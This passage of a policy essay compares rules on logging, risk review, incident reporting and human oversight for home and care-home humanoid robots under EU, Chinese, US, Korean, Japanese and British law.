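For a high-risk system, each duty produces something that the next one needs. The maker's first duty, under Article 9, is to manage risks throughout the system's life. It must consider foreseeable misuse, test the system against thresholds chosen in advance, and revise its assessment as evidence comes in from use. It must also consider whether the system could harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups, which covers both the boy and the resident.

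Article 12 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help people to recognise risks and substantial changes, and to monitor the system after sale and in everyday operation. The Act gives a minimum list of contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their biometrics, so a robot's maker has to work out its own list.

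*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logging inputs, outputs, software versions and errors, as is typical, is not enough to comply. Many serious failures come from confusion about who is responsible or from oversight that nobody exercises. In the lounge, an ordinary log might show that the robot called for help at 15:42, but not that two care workers each assumed the other would go. The criticism is fair, but recording such exchanges also means recording more about staff.

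Article 19 requires the maker to keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Article 26 places the same duty on the deployer for logs under the deployer's control. A private household has no deployer duties, so possibly nobody has to keep a log that a family's robot stores only on board. Six months is also short, given that after the museum robot in Xiangyang kicked a girl, her family and the museum took nine months to settle.

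Article 14, on human oversight, requires the maker to design the system so that people can understand its limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, override it, and stop it in a safe state. A button that cuts the power would hardly meet the last requirement for a two-legged humanoid, because the robot could fall.

The European Commission's *Article 26* summarises the deployer's duties, which are to follow the instructions, assign competent overseers, monitor the system, keep logs, tell the maker and the authorities about risks, and inform affected workers. IAPP warns that an organisational chart is not evidence of oversight. A care home would need to show which worker was responsible on a given night, what should have made that worker intervene, whom the worker could call, and what happened when the robot behaved abnormally.

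Article 72 requires the maker to collect and analyse data on how the system performs after sale, and these data feed into risk management under Article 9. The Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, with a voluntary template, by 2 September 2027. The near-miss rates and hard-stop counts discussed earlier would fit well in such a plan.

### Reporting a serious incident

Article 73 sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the authorities. These include death, serious harm to someone's health, and serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, the maker must report as soon as it establishes a causal link with the AI system or a reasonable likelihood of one. The latest date depends on the event:

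| Event | Latest report after the maker or deployer learns of it |
|---|---|
| Serious harm to health | 15 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Widespread infringement, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |

The maker can send an incomplete report and finish it later. It must investigate, assess the risk and correct the problem. Until it has told the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the cause. If a humanoid scalded a boy, an overnight update that replaced its control model before the maker told the authorities could break the law. A sensible maker would preserve the old model, inform the authorities, and then send out the fix.

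The near miss in the lounge would not have to be reported under Article 73, because nobody came to serious harm. Medical device law is stricter, as it also covers malfunctions that might have led to death or a serious deterioration in health. Manufacturers of medical robots report such events under that law, and Article 73 limits their additional reports to breaches of fundamental rights. The manufacturer might therefore have to report the spill for the medical version of the humanoid but not for the other versions.

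### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III uses and August 2027 for products. Technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later. Articles 72 and 73 kept their original starting date, but they have little practical effect until the rules that define high-risk systems apply.

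The law is more lenient toward models already on the market. A maker that lawfully sells a single emotion-reading humanoid before 2 December 2027 can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, unless it changes the design significantly. Makers that update their software every month may find this exemption hard to rely on. Those that do rely on it have a reason to postpone large improvements, including ones that would make the robot safer.

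The bigger change for home humanoids is in Annex I, where the Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The AI Act applies in full to high-risk AI in Section A products, such as medical devices. Only a few of its articles apply directly to Section B products, and sector law supplies the requirements. The Commission must now add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers given by Parliament and the member states' governments.

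These acts must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements, including Articles 9, 12 and 14, as well as Articles 17 (quality management), 19, 72 and 73. Article 26 is not on the list, so a care home that uses an ordinary humanoid would have no duty under the AI Act to assign trained overseers or keep the robot's logs, whereas one that uses a high-risk medical humanoid would. Member states can partly fill this gap, because the Machinery Regulation allows them to set rules that protect people while machines are in use.

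### Is August 2028 the date of adoption or application?

The Commission must adopt the delegated act before 2 August 2028, because the Official Journal text provides that "Those delegated acts shall apply by 2 August 2028." Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) mistakenly gives that date as the deadline for adoption. The two are easy to confuse because the Omnibus also sets an adoption deadline, 2 August 2027, for separate acts that reduce overlaps between the AI Act and the laws in Section A.

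The European Parliament and the Council, which represents governments, have two months to object to a delegated act on machinery and can extend this by another two. The Commission would have to send them the act by early April 2028 to allow for the full four months. Even if it did, makers would have little time to redesign a robot. Until machinery standards for AI exist, makers can use harmonised standards written for the AI Act, and authorities will presume that a robot built to those standards meets the corresponding machinery requirements.

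### Logs under the Machinery Regulation

Makers' first two logging duties apply from 20 January 2027, before those that start in 2028. Both are in Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, which is unrelated to the AI Act's Annex III.

The first applies, where relevant, to all machines in the Regulation's scope. The control system must enable a "tracing log" of data about interventions and of the versions of safety software uploaded after sale, and the log must stay enabled "for five years after such upload". If a technician uploaded new safety software in March 2027 to raise the humanoid's speed limit, the authorities should still be able to trace the change in February 2032.

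The other applies to machines that have self-evolving behaviour and can operate with varying levels of autonomy. They must be able to record data on the safety-related decisions of software-based safety systems, and this data must be "retained for one year after its collection". Storage is no obstacle, since a year of the humanoid's compact log would take up about 66 gigabytes at 18 megabytes an hour and ten hours a day.

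Both records exist "exclusively to demonstrate the conformity" of the machine with the annex, in response to "a reasoned request from a competent national authority". The boy's mother, a care home or a private investigator therefore cannot demand them under these provisions. On a strict reading, the maker could not use them to look for faults across its fleet either. On a milder reading, the limit applies only to data kept solely because of this duty, and a maker with another legal basis can keep a parallel log. Makers would be wise to keep a separate incident record with its own stated purposes, subject to the privacy rules discussed earlier.

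The decision record also covers less than the sample log entry from the lounge. It would include the separation monitor's choice of a hard stop, because the monitor is a safety system, but it might not include the learned model's proposal to continue to the armchair. In that case, an investigator could see that the safety function worked but not why the robot needed it.

Other provisions support the log by requiring that the robot be able to identify its safety-relevant software at all times and collect evidence of any change to it, authorised or not. Where relevant, a self-evolving robot must also tell its operators what it is going to do and why, in a way they can understand.

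### Robots that change after sale

In the earlier example, the humanoid learned to cut behind the sofa because the lounge was empty most mornings, and under ISO's guidelines nobody was responsible for checking the new route. The Machinery Regulation addresses part of this problem. The maker's risk assessment must cover foreseeable hazards from the ways the robot is intended to evolve, so a maker that designs a robot to learn routes has to consider unsafe ones before sale. The robot must also keep to its defined task and movement space, and neither learning nor an operator may change its settings in a way that could create a hazard.

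A physical or digital change made after sale may count as a substantial modification if the maker did not foresee it. To qualify, the change must create a new hazard or increase an existing risk. It must also make further protection necessary, either through new guards or devices that require changes to the safety control system, or through measures to ensure the machine's stability or strength. Whoever makes such a change takes on the maker's legal duties for the affected machine, including a new conformity assessment.

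If a contractor adapts a care home's humanoid to carry full kettles, and the heavier load makes new balance protection necessary, the contractor legally becomes the manufacturer. A resident's daughter who made the same change to her own robot at home would not, because the Regulation exempts non-professionals who modify a machine for their own use. The exemption is reasonable for someone who cannot write a conformity assessment, but the risk of scalding is the same.

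Some risky updates may fall outside the definition. If a retrained model moves the mug more abruptly, and a lower speed limit would solve the problem, the change might not require new devices or better stability. The AI Act's definition is wider. It covers unplanned changes that affect compliance and changes to a system's intended purpose. It excludes changes that the maker specified in its initial assessment, an approach similar to the FDA's change control plans.

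### Rules that are awkward for a humanoid

The Machinery Regulation seems to have been written for more stable machines. It requires that a power failure not create a hazardous situation and that nothing the machine is holding fall. A two-legged robot carrying a mug of tea fails both requirements when its battery cuts out, because it falls over and drops the mug. If current technology cannot meet a requirement, the maker must come as close to it as possible, but the maker would then have to explain why the robot needs legs instead of wheels.

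Where relevant, an autonomous mobile machine must have a remote supervisory function, and it must not operate when that function is inactive. The supervisor may use the function only to stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position. This might suit a care home with a control desk, but it is unclear who would supervise a robot left to clean while a family is out.

An employee who guides a robot through a chore does more than the Regulation allows a supervisor to do, and fits its definition of a driver, which includes people who steer by remote control. The robot must then stop automatically if it receives no valid signal within a set time. An autonomous machine's control system must perform the safety functions by itself, even when a remote supervisor gives the orders. These rules closely match the precautions recommended earlier for remote operators.

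### Should the AI Act have kept machines?

The main argument for moving machinery is that one robot should not need two assessments of the same safety function. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from the French occupational-risk organisation EUROGIP, explains that a maker should in principle no longer have to assess an AI component under the AI Act and then the whole machine under the Machinery Regulation. The auditors of the hospital cleaning robots had to consider both laws, so the burden was real. Machinery specialists may also be better at judging whether a detector leaves a robot enough distance to brake.

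Supporters can add that the Omnibus requires the delegated acts to ensure protection consistent with the AI Act. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* records 423 votes in favour of the whole package, 57 against and 174 abstentions. But it is hard to judge whether protection will stay the same before the delegated acts exist, and EUROGIP cautions that the result will depend on their content.

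*Digital Omnibus on AI*, by KAN, a German commission on workplace safety and standards, notes that the change came at short notice and "long remained contentious". One objection is that the change may have been unnecessary. Recital 37 of the Omnibus describes the AI Act as complementing product laws "without duplicating them", and cites articles that already let makers combine their risk and quality management under both. Better guidance on those articles might have solved much of the problem.

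Another objection is that the AI Act also protects fundamental rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination, whereas the delegated acts are to add "health and safety requirements". If the humanoid understands residents with a foreign accent less well, a machinery assessor should care when it misses the word "stop", but may have no clear requirement to apply when it only serves those residents last.

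A single assessment makes sense for braking distances and safety functions. The case for the move is much weaker for deployer duties, because the Machinery Regulation mainly covers manufacturers and the Omnibus does not require the Commission to carry over Article 26. Someone most needs to be responsible for watching the robot in care homes, so national legislators should not assume that the delegated acts will assign that responsibility.

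### Product safety, cybersecurity and liability

The General Product Safety Regulation (2023/988) has covered consumer products since December 2024 and fills gaps left by more specific laws. Makers must report, without undue delay, accidents in which a consumer product caused death or serious harm to health. This duty applies to home humanoids today, even if they are never classified as high-risk under the AI Act.

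Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act (2024/2847) has required makers of connected products to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. If someone used a flaw to watch residents through the humanoid's cameras, the maker would have to report it under this Act, even though the AI Act might never require a report. The rest of the Cyber Resilience Act applies from 11 December 2027, according to CMS. It does not cover medical devices, which have their own security requirements.

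The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) may give manufacturers the strongest reason to keep good logs. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects whether or not they were at fault. An injured person normally has to prove the defect, the damage and that one caused the other, which is hard when the evidence is on the manufacturer's computers.

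Under the Directive, a claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If the maker does not, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that the defect or the causal link is likely, and the court must then presume it. The maker can rebut any of these presumptions.

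If the boy had been burned and his mother had sued, a maker that claimed to have lost the recording, as Tesla did in the Florida case, might start the trial with a presumption against it. With a complete log, the maker could show that the robot braked in time and that the tea spilled because somebody had taken off the lid. Claimants generally have three years to sue after they learn of the damage, the defect and who is responsible, so records of serious incidents should be kept much longer than the six months or one year that the other laws prescribe.

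### Which mechanism applies from when

The table assumes that the household humanoid counts as a machine and not as an appliance.

| Mechanism | Law | From when |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of serious accidents with consumer products | General Product Safety Regulation | 13 December 2024 |
| Reports of exploited security flaws within 24 and 72 hours | Cyber Resilience Act | 11 September 2026 |
| Disclosure of evidence in court, with presumed defects | Product Liability Directive | Products marketed after 9 December 2026 |
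| Risk assessment that includes foreseeable learned behaviour | Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| Five-year log of interventions and safety-software versions | Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| One-year record of safety-related decisions, for self-evolving machines | Machinery Regulation | 20 January 2027 |
| Lifetime risk management, logs, oversight, deployer duties and incident reports for emotion recognition | AI Act | 2 December 2027 |
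| The same duties for high-risk AI in medical devices, with most incident reports under medical device law | AI Act | 2 August 2028 |
| Equivalent duties for makers of machines with high-risk AI, but not for deployers | Machinery Regulation, through delegated acts still to come | By 2 August 2028 |

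## Rules in China, the United States and other countries

Neither China nor the United States seems to have a binding rule yet on what a home humanoid robot must log. China is planning one as part of a large programme of standards. The United States relies on general laws about product safety, privacy and liability, most of which predate these robots.

### China's standards and identity codes

On 28 February 2026, a technical committee of China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) released a national standard system for humanoids and embodied AI. A standard system is a plan that sorts current and future standards into groups. This one has six, and the committee wants the safety and ethics group to apply throughout a robot's life, according to Xinhua's *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI* (2026). SESEC's *China's First Standards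 System for Humanoid Robots and Embodied Intelligence*, from a European project that follows Chinese standardisation, adds that the committee published a first list of 52 standards.

Robot makers have a strong position on this committee. MIIT's *List of Members of the First Standardization Technical Committee on Humanoid Robots* (2026) names a ministry official as chairman, with Wang Xingxing of Unitree and Peng Zhihui of AgiBot among the deputies. Wang and Peng probably know better than most officials what a robot can record. But Unitree also has an interest in how easily investigators can trace an accident, since it probably made the robot that kicked the boy in Urumqi.

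By late May, the committee had launched a platform in Beijing that gives each humanoid robot an identity code. Beijing Daily's *China's First Full-Lifecycle Management Service Platform for Humanoid Robots Launched in Beijing* (2026) reports that the code has 29 characters, with two for the country, four for the company, six for the model and seventeen for the individual robot. Anyone who scans the code with a phone can see the manufacturer, model and production date, according to Guangming Daily's *Humanoid Robots Are Getting ID Codes* (2026).

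The platform is accompanied by a standard for managing robots throughout their life. According to Xinhua's *人形机器人拥有“身份证”* (2026), companies must register every humanoid sold or used in China. A service firm needs authorisation to replace a key part, and must then link the code to the robot again and retest the robot. A robot's data must be wiped before it is recycled. By early June, the platform had issued codes to about 28,000 robots.

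The codes should make clear which robot was involved in an accident, but they do not show what the robot did. Xinhua's account mentions retesting only after a change of parts, so a new model controlling the robot might not trigger a test.

The standard may also be voluntary. Beijing Daily writes that it "mandates" the codes, but SESEC lists it as a sector standard, and under Chinese law only national standards can be mandatory.

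In August, MIIT published a draft plan for at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028. The plan covers coding rules for identities, ways to grade what robots can do, and ethical and social-impact assessments, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). Readers can infer little from the number of standards about what any one of them will require of a robot in a care home.

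The first six national standards for humanoids followed in October and take effect on 1 April 2027. 家电网's *首批人形机器人领域国家标准发布* (2026) reports that five of them set technical requirements, for example on perception and decision-making, while the sixth covers platforms for testing humanoids in simulation. Common platforms will make different manufacturers' simulated results easier to compare, though not necessarily more realistic.

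### China's guidelines on oversight and reassessment

China's science ministry published ethics guidelines for robot research and development on 30 November, and these are the closest Chinese document to continuous risk assessment. Developers should build in ways for people to take control and pause, adjust or end a robot's operation, according to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026). For robots that keep learning, developers should also define which decisions the robot may make alone and at which points a person must confirm, according to Xinhua's *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发* (2026). Robots for children, older people or people with disabilities need a special risk assessment.

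Developers should also repeat the risk assessment after a major technical update, new functions, greater autonomy or a change of use, and keep records. *释放机器人创新潜能 守住人类安全底线* (科技日报 [Science and Technology Daily], 2026) quotes the expert Li Tao, who defines supervision as a real ability to understand, judge and intervene. A night worker who has never used the robot's stop button would not meet that definition.

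However, the ministry issued the guidelines for researchers' reference (人民日报 [People's Daily], *智能机器人研发迎伦理指引*, 2026), so they are not binding. They also focus on development and give care homes little guidance on matters such as staffing a night shift.

A separate regulation covers who reviews the ethics of AI projects. The draft of MIIT's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* required organisations that create AI systems to set up an ethics review committee or hire an outside one. China released the final trial version in April 2026. An ethics committee could repeat a robot's risk review after an update, but a committee inside the manufacturer would have the same conflict of interest as an in-house auditor.

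### The nine mandatory standards proposed in December

On 2 December, MIIT proposed drafting nine mandatory national standards for humanoids. Its notice, *关于公开征求《人形机器人 电气安全要求》等9项强制性国家标准制修订计划项目意见的公示* (2026), invites comments on the plan from 3 to 9 December. None of the standards is in force, and MIIT could still change or drop any of them.

*Humanoid robot ethics standard* (Stan, 2026) lists the subjects of the standards: electrical safety, mechanical safety, chargers, electromagnetic compatibility, cryptography, sensitive personal data, data recording, management of the whole machine, and ethics. The data recording standard could matter most to accident investigators, but the ethics standard has attracted more attention. Stan and Xinhua's *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (2026) describe the ethics standard's main requirements, each of which would raise difficulties in a care home.

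| Proposed requirement | Difficulty in a care home |
|---|---|
| Traceable responsibility, with duties for developers, makers, operators, regulators and recyclers | The "operator" could be the care home or a company that drives the robot remotely |
| A unique identity code that nobody can alter | The code identifies the robot but does not protect its log |
| Deletion of stored data within set time limits, and permanent erasure when the robot is scrapped | A short limit could destroy evidence |
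| Confirmation by the user before intimate physical contact | A resident with dementia may be unable to confirm, and a robot cannot ask before catching someone who falls |
| A one-touch switch for the robot's emotional mode | The switch does not stop the robot's arms or legs |

MIIT will have to reconcile the rules on deleting data with those on recording it, for example by suspending deletion once someone reports an injury. Without such a suspension, a three-month limit would have erased the log during the nine-month dispute over the Xiangyang kick.

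Xinhua and Stan mention oversight duties for operators and regulators, but no control that lets a bystander stop the robot from moving. MIIT may intend to cover such a control under mechanical safety.

### What US agencies can require

In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees most products sold to households. It does not approve robots before sale, but a company must report to it within 24 hours of learning that a product may have a defect that could create a substantial hazard, even if nobody has been hurt. A company that is unsure may first investigate for up to ten working days. If a near miss with hot tea in a family's living room pointed to a braking defect, the maker would probably have to report it.

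The CPSC can also seek a recall or set a mandatory standard. But Ingold (2026), in *The Robot in Your Living Room Has No Rulebook*, points out that the agency has not finalised a standard for consumer robots with AI, and that its frameworks are designed for products that barely change after leaving the factory. A humanoid sold only to care homes may fall outside the CPSC's authority because it may not count as a consumer product.

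The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require much more, but only if the maker intends the robot for a medical purpose. Depending on the risk, the maker may need authorisation before sale. It must also keep records of complaints and report serious injuries and certain malfunctions. These rules, including those on the change control plans described earlier, do not apply to a robot that only does household tasks such as bringing tea.

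The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against unfair or deceptive business practices. It could take action if a maker promised to blur visitors' faces and then showed them unblurred to remote operators, but it cannot set technical requirements such as a braking distance. It also enforces a children's privacy rule that requires a parent's verifiable consent before an online service knowingly collects personal data from a child under 13. A maker might argue that it did not know a child was in the room, but this would be harder if the robot had logged "probably a child (81%)", as in the sample entry from the lounge.

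For a home humanoid with no medical purpose, none of the three agencies seems to require an event log, regular risk reviews after sale or a stop control suited to a legged robot.

### State privacy laws and lawsuits

State laws cover some of what the robot records about people. Ingold counted 15 state privacy frameworks in March, and a US litigator writing later on Mondaq put the number at about 20. The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act may be the strictest for a robot with cameras. It requires informed written consent before a company collects identifiers such as face geometry, and damages range from $1,000 to $5,000 per violation. If a robot scanned the faces of 200 visitors without consent, and each counted as one violation, damages would total between $200,000 and $1 million. A maker can avoid most of this risk by detecting people without identifying them.

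Ingold also mentions newer AI laws in Colorado, California and Texas, but they would do little about a household accident like a spilled mug. Colorado's law, for example, is aimed at AI that influences decisions such as who gets a job or a loan.

After an injury, the main remedy is a lawsuit against the maker for a defective design, a manufacturing defect or a failure to warn. The Mondaq article argues that a robot that learns has no fixed design to challenge. This is a problem if the robot's model changes in the home, but many models change only when the maker sends an update. In that case, the design is the version that was running at the time of the injury. The article lists that version, decision logs and sensor data among the evidence a claimant would need.

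Insurance may not cover every harm a robot causes. A homeowner's policy might pay if the robot injures a visitor but not if it records the visitor unlawfully. A cyber policy might cover a data breach, but most exclude bodily injury. Families and care homes should ask their insurers what is covered before they buy a robot.

### Ingold's proposal for federal rules

Ingold, who works in AI governance, proposes that US requirements should depend on what a robot can physically do and how autonomous it is.

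| Tier | Robots | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stationary assistants, such as smart speakers | Low |
| 2 | Mobile robots that do not handle objects, such as robot vacuum cleaners | Moderate |
| 3 | Mobile robots with arms and hands, such as home robots | High |
| 4 | Humanoids in elder care, child care or medical care | Highest |

The humanoid in the lounge would be in the top tier, while a wheeled robot with one arm would apparently be in the third, even if it carried the same tea to the same resident. It is also unclear where a humanoid belongs when a family buys it to look after a frail grandmother at home. Tiers based on the robot's tasks and the people nearby would avoid both problems.

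The proposal links these tiers to liability. A maker that followed its tier's safety framework would be liable only for negligence, while one that did not would be strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of negligence. This would reward compliance, but it could leave some injured people worse off, because most states already impose strict liability for manufacturing defects. The boy's mother would need the robot's records to prove negligence, so Ingold's framework should require makers to keep those records and hand them over.

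Ingold also wants makers to report injuries, near misses, privacy violations, unexpected autonomous behaviour and cybersecurity incidents. One model is the US rule that employers must report a work-related death within eight hours. The proposal sets no threshold for near misses, and current law does not make clear which agency should receive the reports. Ingold suggests a lead agency or a new "National Robotics Safety Board". Ingold also recommends assessing robots before sale, with change control plans for updates.

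### The case against new federal rules

Ingold concedes that assessments before sale cost money and could put US companies at a disadvantage against competitors that face lighter rules. The boundaries between tiers would sometimes seem arbitrary. New federal rules are also politically unlikely for now, since President Trump has ordered a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. The Senate, however, rejected a ten-year moratorium on such laws.

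A stronger objection is that it is too early for detailed federal rules. Few humanoids work in American homes, so officials would have to write the requirements with hardly any accident data, and might lock in designs that engineers would soon improve on. The CPSC can already demand reports and seek recalls, and courts can award damages. Voluntary standards such as UL 3300 are easier to revise than federal rules, and the CPSC's statute requires it to rely on a voluntary standard if the standard would reduce the risk enough and most companies would follow it.

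This is a good argument against prescribing how a robot should brake, but a much weaker one against requiring logs and incident reports, which would supply the missing accident data. Recalls and lawsuits also work better when someone can establish what the robot did.

### South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. It places extra duties on companies that provide "high-impact" AI, a category that includes AI in healthcare and medical devices. These companies must manage risks, arrange human oversight and keep documents that show their safety measures. The Act probably covers a care robot that is a medical device but not one that serves tea. Unlike an event log, the required documents would not show when the robot braked.

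Since April 2024, Japan's long-term care insurance has paid a supplement to care facilities that use technology such as sensors that monitor residents in bed. To qualify, a facility must have a committee that meets at least every three months and reviews accidents and near misses caused by the equipment. This requirement applies only to facilities that claim the supplement, and the government designed it more for sensors and communication devices than for robots with arms. But such a committee could easily review a humanoid's hard stops as well.

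The United Kingdom's voluntary guide, BS 8611, covers a robot's design and operation throughout its life, according to BSI. Binding duties come from general workplace law. In Great Britain, employers must keep work equipment safe and, where appropriate, provide controls within easy reach that safely bring it to a safe condition. Legislators wrote this requirement for ordinary machines, but it would also rule out a button that made a humanoid robot fall over. These duties do not apply to a family's own robot.

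### How the approaches compare

The table includes rules that have yet to take effect and guidance that nobody has to follow.

| Place | What must be recorded | Who reviews risk after sale | Who must be able to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Interventions and safety-software versions, plus safety-related decisions if the machine is self-evolving | The maker | Overseers assigned by the deployer, for some high-risk AI |
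| China | Identity and registration, with a standard on data recording proposed | The developer, after major changes (guidelines only) | People with authority over the robot (guidelines only) |
| United States, non-medical home robots | No specific log | The maker, when it learns of a possible hazard | No specific rule |
| South Korea, high-impact AI | Documents on safety measures | The company that provides the AI | People the company assigns to oversight |
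| Japan, facilities that claim the supplement | No specific robot log | The facility's committee, at least every three months | No specific rule |
| Great Britain, workplaces | No specific robot log | The employer | Workers, through stop controls within reach |

These differences would affect what the boy's mother could find out if the tea had scalded him. In Shanghai, she could scan the robot's code and learn who made it, but she might have no more success getting the log than the girl's mother in Xiangyang. In Chicago, her lawyer could demand the log in court, but the maker might never have kept one. US courts can penalise a company that destroys evidence when it expects a lawsuit, but are unlikely to penalise one whose robot routinely overwrote the video before anyone complained. In Munich, a court could presume that the robot was defective if the maker defied an order to disclose the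 log.

None of the EU, Chinese or British rules makes a particular person responsible for being able to stop a robot in a private home, even if a family goes out while a humanoid makes tea for a grandmother with dementia. The EU's deployer duties do not apply to private households, China's guidelines are for developers, and British workplace law is for employers.
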